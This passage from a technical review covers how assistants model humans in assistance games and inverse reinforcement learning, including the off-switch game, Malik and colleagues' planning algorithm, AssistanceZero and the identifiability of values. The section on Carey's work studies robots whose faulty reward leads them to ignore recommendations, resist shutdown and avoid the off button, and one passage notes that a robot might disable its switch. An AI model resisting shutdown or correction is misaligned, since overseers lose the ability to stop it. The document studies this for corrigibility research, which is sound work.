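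The robot also has no reason to wait if the human's choice is unrelated to the act's value. If the human allows half of all acts at random, waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2. Fixing the policy in advance doesn't cause this problem, since p was fixed too. The robot gains from waiting only if the policy depends on what the human values.

When the robot's belief about the act's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes

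incentive = σ² × average slope of π^H − |μ| × probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess

The slope is how much the probability of permission rises for each extra unit of value. With a rational human and μ = 2, the incentive to wait is about 3.07 if σ = 10, but 0.008 if σ = 1. Making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants would strengthen the incentive, but it would also make the robot less useful.

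*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula are usually unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, considered several kinds of bounded rationality and again found that a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

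If the robot assumes a value of p that is too high or too low, it can get less than it could have. If it assumes p = 0.5 and the human never errs, it acts at once and gets 2 when it could have got 6. If it assumes p = 0 and the human errs 45 per cent of the time, it waits and gets 1.5 when it could have got 2. It does worst with a human who has the two buttons mixed up, because waiting is then worth −4. The game also leaves out other ways of learning what the act is worth. A robot that had one of these might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

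### When the error is elsewhere in the robot

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a correct human model isn't enough to make a robot accept shutdown. In Carey's games, the human recommends actions and the robot decides whether to follow them. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then expects 2 or 54 from the risky action, both more than 1, so no recommendation can change its choice. In 5 per cent of all cases, the robot has this error and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. The other cases are worth at most 2 each and add no more than 1.9, so the human's expected payoff is negative whatever they do.

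Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The robot treats the instruction to shut down as evidence about θ, and under the faulty formula carrying on scores higher than shutting down for every value of θ. A robot hard-coded to obey the button does better. The human can recommend the safe action and press the button if the robot takes the risky one. In 90 per cent of cases this earns 1, and in the rest it earns 0.

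But the losses return if the robot can go around the place where the button works. The robot knows that the human very occasionally gives a wrong order, so it can reliably avoid shutdown only by staying away from the button. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this either, because robots that work correctly then shut down too.

The human model is accurate in all these games. The theorems about deference also assume that the robot's belief about θ is accurate, but in these games a wrong reward function makes the robot misread what θ implies. Carey also shows that checking the robot's predictions of human choices can miss a fault. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same label. It predicts the label of the human's choice perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad action every time. Carey therefore recommends a small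 shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that shutdown works even if the rest of the system has large errors.

### Planning when the human responds to the plan

In the off-switch game, the designer can put any π^H into one formula. This is harder when the interaction lasts many steps, because the human's current action depends on how the robot will respond later.

If the human's policy depends only on the state and θ, the human is part of the robot's environment. The robot then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see part of the state. But in an assistance game, the probabilities of the human's actions change with the robot's plan, so the designer can't write them down beforehand.

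The coordinator from the previous section avoids this by choosing the robot's action and the human's rule together. If there are |A^H| human actions, |Θ| values of θ and |A^R| robot actions, the number of choices at each step is

|A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R|

The exponent appears because the coordinator considers every combination of human choices across the values of θ. If each player has four actions, the coordinator has 64 choices when θ has two values and 16,384 when it has six.

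Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and evaluates conditional plans. A conditional plan consists of a robot action for now and, for each possible human action, a plan for the remaining steps. The algorithm stores the value of each plan for every pair of state and θ. When it reaches an earlier step, the values of all the later plans are already in storage, so it can calculate the human's Q-values:

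Q_H(human action) = expected stored value, in the next state, of the plan that follows this human action

A rational human picks the action with the highest Q_H, so the value of the robot's plan is

value = reward now + γ × highest Q_H

This works because the human has full information. A player unsure of θ would have to average the stored values over their beliefs, but Hadfield-Menell points out that a fully informed player's belief puts all its weight on one state, so a single stored value is enough. Once the robot's plan is fixed, the choice of a human with one θ doesn't affect the best choice for a human with another, so the algorithm can find the best action for each θ separately. With three human actions and ten values of θ, it calculates 30 Q-values for each plan and state, whereas the coordinator has 59,049 rules to consider. The algorithm uses the robot's belief at the end, when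 it picks the plan with the highest average value under that belief.

Malik and colleagues use a kitchen as their example. A sandwich needs two portions of bread and one of meat, and a soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In each round, the person and the robot can each prepare one portion or do nothing. Suppose there are two rounds, the right dish is worth 1, there is no discounting, and extra ingredients spoil the dish. The robot's plan is to prepare meat first. If the person meanwhile prepares tomatoes or nothing, the robot then prepares bread, and otherwise it does nothing. If the person makes no mistakes in the second round, their Q-values in the first are:

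| Person's first action | Q-value if they want soup | Q-value if they want a sandwich |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomatoes | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |

A rational person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich starts with bread or waits. The plan is therefore worth 1 for both dishes.

### Inserting a different human

Taking the highest Q-value is just one rule for choosing an action. Malik and colleagues replace it with any rule π_H that turns Q-values into probabilities:

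value = reward now + γ × sum over human actions of π_H(action | Q-values) × Q_H(action)

The rest of the algorithm stays the same. With a Boltzmann rule and β = 1 in the first round, someone who wants soup picks tomatoes with probability e ÷ (e + 3), or 0.48, and someone who wants a sandwich makes a suitable choice with probability 0.73. If the two dishes are equally likely, the plan is now worth 0.60, or 0.99 with β = 5. The algorithm compares all the robot's plans in this way, so a different rule can make it choose a different plan.

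Malik and colleagues prove that the plan is optimal when the human is rational. Their argument doesn't hold for every noisy human, because making a bad option worse can improve a noisy person's choices. At β = 1, someone choosing between outcomes worth 1 and 0 gets 0.73 on average, but if the second outcome is worth −10, they almost always avoid it and get nearly 1. A robot that could commit to responding badly to mistakes might therefore do better than one that always responds to them as well as it can, but value iteration discards plans with such bad responses.

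The designer still has to supply the rule. Malik and colleagues require it to depend on Q-values that take the robot's future behaviour into account, so the modelled person must know how the robot will respond. This excludes a literal person, who might start a soup with bread because soup needs bread. In the example, the robot would do nothing and the soup would fail. A designer can still plan for a literal person by treating them as part of the environment, but the problem is then an ordinary POMDP. The requirement also excludes people who are still learning what they like, because they don't know θ and so can't calculate these Q-values.

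### What changed in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues first compared running times with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Coordinator method | Generalised update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the coordinator method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new method took five seconds. Approximate versions of the update handled larger problems, including one with about 10 billion states, but Lazarski and Fisac still consider planning over beliefs too slow for a robot to do while working with someone.

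The faster algorithm let Malik and colleagues compare solutions of the game with ordinary IRL in larger kitchens. With three ingredients, pairs that followed the game's solution always made the right dish. IRL pairs, in which the person ignored the robot and the robot expected this, failed up to half the time. In the game's solution for soup and sandwich, a person who wants a sandwich does nothing at first. Someone cooking alone would waste a turn by doing this, but here the robot can infer that the person doesn't want soup.

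In another experiment with four recipes, they varied the simulated person's behaviour and the robot's human model separately. These are the percentages of dishes that came out right:

| Person's actual behaviour | Robot assumes pedagogic, rational | Robot assumes pedagogic, noisy | Robot assumes literal, rational | Robot assumes literal, noisy | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic, rational | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 94 |
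| Pedagogic, noisy | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 | 91 |
| Literal, rational | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 | 70 |
| Literal, noisy | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 | 41 |

The person's behaviour affected success far more than the robot's model of it. Three of the four robots averaged about 76 per cent success, and the fourth, which assumed a literal, noisy person, averaged 66 per cent. That robot was the best partner for the person it was designed for, but it did worse with pedagogic people, whose signals were clearer than its model predicted. Small differences in the table probably mean little. For example, the robot that assumes a literal, rational person is by definition the best response to that person, yet it scored 70 per cent with them while another robot scored 74.

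A pilot study gives some evidence about whether real people teach. Twelve people cooked with a robot from the game's solution and with an IRL robot, and the experimenters told them which one expected to be taught. The first robot did clearly better with five possible recipes, but not with two, three or four, and ten of the 12 preferred it. Many said they behaved the same way with both robots, and one described picking ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. Most participants had technical backgrounds and the task lasted only two rounds, so this is weak evidence about how people would behave in longer tasks.

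### Planning against a supplied human in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (2025) applied the same idea to a problem with far too many goals to list. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten block types. The assistant can't see the house plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. Each correct change to a block scores +1 and each wrong one scores −1.

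The researchers fixed a human model first and then trained the assistant as a best response to it. This turns the game back into a POMDP, but PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, still failed. At first the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and reduced its reward. After careful tuning, it built 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network takes in everything that has happened so far and has four outputs: promising assistant actions, the expected future reward, the probable block at each position in the finished house, and the person's probable next action. To choose an action, the assistant repeats these steps many times:

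1. Pick an assistant action that looks good or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction and work out the next state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
4. Continue until the search reaches a new situation, then use the network's estimate of future reward to update the value of the actions that led there.

The supplied human model plays the person during training, and the network learns from these games to predict the person's actions and the house. With an imitation-based human model, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the simulated person needed 158 block changes, compared with 200 when building alone.

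The researchers compared eight human models. Two were reward-maximising planners, one of them trained with PPO and a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people, using the games they played alone, the games they played with a human assistant, or both. The last three combined each imitator with a search for high reward, a method called piKL. Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts people's actions, and lower is better. The table shows the two planners and the versions of the other models trained on all the recordings:

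| Builder | Cross-entropy, people building alone | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO planner | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The planners built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The imitator predicted actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Adding search made its predictions slightly worse but brought its speed close to that of people. The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight simulated people. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, even though the imitator was better at predicting single actions. Those trained with the two planners did worst.

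Sixteen people then each built a house four times: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's usefulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, after someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

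This is good evidence that planning against a supplied human model can help real people. It is weaker evidence about which human model to supply, because the user study included only the assistant trained with the piKL model, and the comparison among the eight models used simulated people. Malik and colleagues require the human model to calculate how the assistant will respond, which these models don't do. They can reproduce teaching only if the recorded players taught their human assistant.

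### Good advice for the wrong user

A human model can matter even when the assistant knows exactly what the person wants. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) studies an assistant that can only make suggestions. The user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise follows their own policy.

In their example, going left earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left at first and so earns 0.5, but would choose at random if they ever reached the second choice. The best plan for the task is to go right twice, so an assistant that ignores the user suggests this. The user rejects the first suggestion with probability 1 − α and earns 0.5. If they accept it, they earn 1 when they also accept the second, and 0 on average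 when they don't. The expected reward is

(1 − α) × 0.5 + α²

For any α between 0 and 0.5, the user earns less than the 0.5 they would have earned without help. The minimum is 0.44, at α = 0.25. The assistant persuades the user to take a route that is good only for someone who will also follow the next piece of advice.

The remedy is to put the user's policy and α into the planning problem. The assistant then suggests going left when α is below 0.5 and right when it is above 0.5. Dieckow and Murena state that if such an assistant has the correct user model, it never leaves the user worse off than they would be without help.

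In their simulations on a small grid, it earned more than the assistant that ignored the user, especially when the user rejected most suggestions. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept. Overestimation can also hurt performance in the two-choice example, where an assistant that assumes α = 0.8 sends the user right and expects them to earn 0.74, but they earn 0.44 if α is actually 0.25.

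## Inferring the human model together with the values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a designer can't infer both a user's values and a model of the user's habits from the same behaviour without assumptions that no observation could supply.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair, a planner p and a reward function R. The planner is a human model that contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair fits the person if p(R) is the policy the person follows. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so that any difficulty in inferring p and R does not come from a shortage of data.

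Suppose the policy is to pick A over B every time. At least three pairs fit:

| Person | Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational, prefers A | Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational, prefers B | Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| No preferences | Picks A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

Observing more choices can't distinguish these pairs, just as it can't distinguish a positive β from a negative one. But a machine that shops for this person should buy A in the first case and B in the second, and in the third it can buy either.

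The planner in the last row works for any behaviour. A planner that ignores the rewards and always returns the observed policy is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule any out.

A machine can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best one. For every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest regret in a choice between A and B is 2. A machine that always picks A could lose 2, while one that tosses a coin could lose 1 on average, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

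Observing the person in different environments can remove much of the ambiguity that remains when the human model is known. It doesn't help when the model must be inferred too, because someone who maximises R and someone who minimises −R act alike in every environment.

### The argument from simplicity

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, would pick out the true pair. They measure complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object (its Kolmogorov complexity). Their argument has six steps:

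1. Given any pair that fits, a short extra program computes the policy by applying the planner to the reward.
2. Given the policy, another short program builds each of the three degenerate pairs. For the rational person, it assigns reward 1 to whatever the policy does in each state and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits, where c covers the short programs.
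4. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also changes the length by at most c bits, so the true pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
5. The true pair is much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
6. A preference for simplicity therefore favours a degenerate pair over the true one.

Steps 1 to 4 amount to a proof, given a suitable programming language. Step 5 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair has to specify the size of such errors in every situation, whereas the degenerate pairs describe people who never err or who err at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people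 disagree about what is rational, across and within cultures, so dividing behaviour into values and mistakes requires choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

These examples show that the true pair is complex, but step 5 requires it to be more complex than the behaviour. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might be the true planner applied to the true reward. The degenerate pairs would then contain the true pair and be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's best evidence against this possibility is that people have looked for a simple route from behaviour to values for a very long time without finding one. This evidence is modest, because nobody has found a short program for human behaviour either.

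Step 4 survives this objection. Even if the true pair is the simplest of all, its exact opposite is at most c bits longer.

### What the constant hides

In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's probability. If c is 10 bits, two pairs of "comparable" complexity can differ in probability by a factor of 1,024. The proof doesn't establish which of the two is more probable, so the true pair might be a thousand times more probable than its opposite or a thousand times less.

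The choice of programming language can determine which pair has the shortest program. In one invented language, the single symbol 0 could be the program for the true pair, and in another it could be the program for the opposite pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which operations like negation are short, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

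Constants like c matter little in ordinary prediction, because two theories eventually predict different things and the data outweigh any initial advantage. But planner-reward pairs that fit the whole policy never differ in their predictions, so any advantage the language gives one of them is permanent. This is a stronger reason to doubt Occam's razor here than step 5 gives, because it doesn't depend on how complex the true pair is.

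Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, since it runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because one half of each degenerate pair can be trivial. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would probably admit hybrids, such as a planner that ignores rewards in half of all situations, paired with a reward for whatever the person does in the other half.

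### When better predictions don't help

Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 by thinking about mistakes. He doubted that a model of how people depart from rationality would be easier to write down than a complete model of their behaviour. Progress in cognitive science might supply such a model of mistakes, but he thought it more likely to show that the question was badly defined. He suggested that if the brain optimises anything in a principled sense, it is probably reproductive success, which isn't what people want a machine to pursue for them. He thought simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. His doubt goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour can't identify the true pair of human model and values, because he suspects that there may be no true pair.

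Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the problem with Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations. People who know something about addiction may still reject that theory, and they wouldn't want an assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. They draw on experience of addiction and of what people care about, which is hard to state as a formal assumption in a model.

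With realistic amounts of data, a more accurate theory of a person may even predict worse than a crude one, because a detailed model of someone's long-term plans can be wrong in more ways. Steinhardt and Evans compare this with language modelling, where programs that treated sentences as plain strings of words predicted the next word better than programs built on grammatical trees, although linguists describe sentences as trees. The problem is harder because most available records are short snapshots of many different people. Two people who act differently on the same day may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan.

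### Assumptions that could settle it

People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and propose giving some to machines. In the A-or-B case, assuming that people care about something and don't consistently act against their own interests is enough to leave only the rational person. Harder cases need many more assumptions, including judgments about whether Bob's smoking is a mistake and how much of a buyer's offer for chocolate comes from anchoring. A designer who kept adding such judgments until only one pair remained would have written the human model by hand.

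Watching the same person in many tasks helps to infer their values only if they plan the same way each time. Even then, the anti-rational explanation fits every task as well as the rational one. "The same way" is also hard to define, because a single planner could contain a separate rule for each task. Rohin Shah said in a podcast interview with Filan (2020) that he couldn't formally define this assumption. In practice, the assumption becomes a preference for simple planners.

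If the learner already knows some of a person's rewards, it can use them to learn how that person plans. Suppose it knows that someone wants C more than D, and sees them pick C. The choice shows that this person isn't anti-rational, so if they plan the same way when choosing between A and B, picking A shows that they prefer A. The learner needs a source of known rewards, and Filan mentions a method from economics, which is to pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility. This gives an experimenter a known reward for a small task, but it is less clear that people plan the same way when they make decisions about their careers or health.

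Assuming that people are close to optimal also excludes the anti-rational person. But it doesn't exclude a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, because the person is perfectly optimal under that reward. If the learner selects explanations in which the person makes few mistakes, it will treat every mistake as something the person values and infer that Bob loves to smoke. The designer therefore has to restrict the rewards as well, for example by letting them depend only on where a person ends up.

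Another option is to look for evidence inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She can fold, or call and compare hands, and she calls. Calling makes sense if she wants money and expects to win, or if she wants to charm Bob by losing to him and expects to lose. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

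Her reasoning could reveal what she wants. If she worked out her chances from the cards and called because they were above one half, she wants the money. If she judged her chances from Bob's confidence and called because they were below one half, she wants Bob to win. To use this evidence, the observer must know which part of her brain activity represents her chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann can identify it from the variable names in their imaginary program, but neurons have no such names.

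Asking Alice what she wants is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and the complete table of human behaviour that Christiano imagines already includes it. Interpreting the answer therefore requires a model of when people report their wishes accurately. Steinhardt and Evans mention the plausible view that choices show someone's values more reliably after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, but this is another normative assumption.

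### A planner learned from data

Shah and colleagues tested several of these assumptions in simulation. Their planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a standard planning algorithm. It takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. The learner can compute how small changes to the network's weights or to the rewards would alter that policy, so it can fit one while holding the other fixed.

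All versions assume that the person plans the same way in similar environments. One version also assumes that some rewards are known. In that version, the learner trains the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, freezes the network, and infers the rewards behind 1,000 other policies.

Another version needs no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. The learner first trains the network on 7,000 simulated optimal policies and uses it to make a first estimate of the person's rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the person's policies. Only the initial training keeps the network close to an optimal planner. Shah told Filan that this was the first approach he had thought of, and agreed that a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would be easier to control.

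The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. One planner was optimal. The others were naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and two that were overconfident or underconfident about their moves succeeding. Each also had a noisy version that made Boltzmann choices. Shah and colleagues scored each learner by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. The table averages their published percentages over the six people of each kind:

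| Learner's planner | People without noise | People with noise | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained on optimal people | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann people | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact near-optimal planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |

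With neither assumption, the learner earned almost nothing, about as much as random rewards would, but it predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the learner that started near optimal. It was also more accurate for the hyperbolic, short-sighted and overconfident people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem, in which a learner can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong rewards.

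Both assumptions fixed this, and the learned planners beat both fixed networks on average. Much of the advantage came from not having to know whether people were noisy. Among people without noise, the network that assumed optimality did as well as the learned planners, although five of the six people were biased. Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters. The learner with known rewards scored 98.5 per cent on the naive version and 98.8 per cent on the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 for the network trained on Boltzmann people. The learner that started near optimal did no better than that network overall on these two. Shah had expected known rewards to help much more than near-optimality, and was surprised by how small the average difference was.

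Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning biases was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network, and they recommended a middle ground between learning biases flexibly and building in what researchers already know about them. The table supports their conclusion for people without noise. For the optimal person, the exact planner scored 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 and 88.5 for the learned planners. For noisy people, the exact planner scored only 48 per cent, far below the learned planners, because its assumption about them was wrong. An exact Boltzmann planner would have been a stronger competitor, and Shah told Filan that it would do better than the network trained to imitate one.

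By 2020 Shah mostly agreed that the Boltzmann model was a reasonable choice, although it tends to make systematic mistakes look like preferences. He also said he wouldn't bet on the learned-planner algorithm mattering for the alignment of very advanced AI.

### Tracking values and biases during a task

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) takes a middle course of this kind. The designer supplies a family of human models with unknown settings, and an assistant infers those settings along with the reward parameter θ while it gives advice. "Zero-shot" means the assistant has never seen the person work on this problem.

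In this model, the person first chooses an action by the Boltzmann formula, using Q-values that their biases may distort. They then make a second Boltzmann choice, between that action and the assistant's suggestion. After each reaction, the assistant updates its joint belief about θ and the biases. It plans by simulating many futures, each with a person drawn from this belief, so it can account for the value of suggestions that would reveal more about the person.

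Suppose an assistant suggests a museum far from the route of a planned day trip, and the person declines. They may dislike museums, or they may be anchored to their plan and refuse to consider anything far from it. If each of these is independently true with probability 1/2, and only an unanchored museum lover would accept, the probability that the person likes museums falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An assistant that assumed nobody was anchored would lower it to 0. If the person then accepts a museum right beside the route, the assistant can conclude that they like museums and are anchored.

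De Peuter and Kaski simulated 75 such trips, with 100 possible stops. About half of the people would not consider adding any stop more than 500 metres from their route. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred this bias did significantly better than versions that assumed either that everyone had it or that no one did.

In a second task, simulated managers who overestimated or underestimated demand decided how much of each of three products to make. They earned 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice. When a machine watched them first, inferred their rewards and biases, and then took over, the result was 165.6. A machine that knew the true rewards earned 187.6.

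The advantage over machines that take over isn't strong evidence for better inference. De Peuter and Kaski thought the differences in inference were too small to explain it, and attributed it more to people's ability to ignore bad advice. The comparison with assistants that assumed a fixed bias is better evidence that inferring biases helps. But the experiments tested only simulated people from the family of models that the assistant used. That family also includes no models of anti-rational people, so the designer made a normative assumption before the assistant observed anything.

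In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study medical records. They keep the assumption that people are close to optimal and ask how much information the observer would have to be missing for it to hold. In their example, doctors give Treatment A to the 25 per cent of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest, but the records omit blood pressure. Ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. It is equally possible that every decision was right and that the reason for choosing A is missing from the records.

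Their algorithm first fits one reward function to all the patients. It then holds this function fixed and looks for the smallest corrections to it, patient by patient, that make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. The total size of the corrections indicates how much relevant information may be missing. The algorithm has to penalize large corrections, because unlimited ones could reward whatever each doctor did. In their experiments, the corrections grew when more of the relevant information was missing, but changed little when unimportant details were removed.

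The size of the corrections can't show whether the doctors were right. If they had given Treatment A to a random quarter of their patients, the records and corrections in the example would look the same. Benac and colleagues say the choice between the two explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors, and they chose to trust the doctors.

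## Which errors in the human model leave the inferred values correct

Behaviour alone can't show that a human model is right, so a designer should expect to use one that is at least slightly wrong. Some wrong models still lead to the right values. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (AAAI 2023) identifies which errors in the three standard models leave the inferred values correct.

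### What it means to tolerate an error

Let f be the human model that the learner assumes, and g the process that really turns a person's values into behaviour. Each takes a reward function and returns a policy. If the person's true reward function is R, the learner sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ that explains it:

f(R′) = g(R)

The model f is robust to g if every R′ that fits is equivalent to R, whatever R happens to be. The definition adds three conditions:

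- f and g differ, since otherwise there is no error to tolerate.
- g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f, because nothing then determines what the learner would infer.
- f leads to an equivalent reward function when f is the correct model. Without this condition, f could pass by luck, because g happened to avoid the cases that f can't tell apart.

Two reward functions are equivalent by a weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and by a stronger standard if they rank all policies in the same order. The weaker standard is enough for a machine that can compute an optimal policy and carry it out. Most machines cannot do this, and they may need the full ranking. In a later summary, Skalse wrote that neither standard exactly captures what matters, and that the stronger one may be too strict.

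The ranking includes random policies, so it depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. If three actions have rewards of 3, 1.4 and 0, choosing between the best and the worst by coin toss gives 1.5 on average, slightly more than the middle action.

### Changes that preserve the ranking

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

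- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** is the change that made a love of walking indistinguishable from a love of the café meal. It subtracts the potential Φ of the starting state from every policy's total, so the order stays the same.
- **Redistribution over next states** applies when the reward for an action depends on where the action leads. Suppose the café has a queue half the time. A reward of −1 for every walk has the same effect as 0 when there is no queue and −2 when there is one. Any such change is allowed if it keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same.

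The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where each transition's weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy makes it. Two such sums rank all policies the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling the reward produces the multiple, and shaping it produces the constant. Any remaining difference between the rewards leaves every policy's value unchanged, and shaping and redistribution account for all such differences.

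Many more changes to the rewards preserve just the optimal policies. In a single choice, the rewards can change in any way that leaves the same actions with the highest reward, so 3, 1.4 and 0 could become 3, −50 and 2.9.

### The lemma behind the results

Call a change to the reward function harmless if the result is always equivalent to the original under the chosen standard. Skalse and Abate's central lemma concerns any model f that meets the third condition above. It says that f is robust to g exactly when g has the same effect as making some harmless change t to the reward function and then applying f:

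g(R) = f(t(R))

The real person must therefore behave as the learner's model predicts for someone with harmlessly different values.

To prove this, first suppose g has this form. The learner then sees f(t(R)) and infers a reward function equivalent to t(R), and therefore to R. Conversely, suppose f is robust to g, and let t(R) be the reward function the learner infers when the true reward function is R. Then t is harmless because f is robust to g, and f(t(R)) equals g(R) because the inferred reward function fits the behaviour.

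To find every error that a model tolerates, one can list the changes to the rewards that are harmless under the chosen standard and apply the model to the rewards after each change. The result is an error only if the change alters the behaviour that the model predicts. A model therefore tolerates errors only if its predictions depend on something about the rewards that doesn't matter under that standard.

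### The optimality model tolerates nothing

The optimality model has no such dependence. Skalse and Abate assume that it uses only the set of actions a person takes in each state, since the frequencies of equally good actions don't indicate their worth. Suppose first that the person takes every optimal action at least sometimes. A single choice among three actions has seven possible sets of best actions, and the weaker standard divides reward functions into seven classes, one for each set. If a person departs from the model for even one reward function, the learner sees the wrong set and infers the wrong class.

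Occasional slips are enough to make the learner infer the wrong values. Someone who picks three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 sometimes takes each of them, so the learner concludes that they are equally good. Habits can also mislead the learner. A person who likes tea and coffee equally but always takes tea looks the same as one who prefers tea.

Under the stronger standard, the optimality model fails even when it is correct, because seven sets can't distinguish between infinitely many rankings. The longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), adds one exception, a single choice between two actions, where there are only three rankings: the first action is better, the second is better, or they tie.

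### The Boltzmann model and the best action

The Boltzmann model does much better under the weaker standard. It finds the right optimal policies for any person who, in every state,

1. takes every action with some probability, and
2. takes the actions with the highest Q-value most often.

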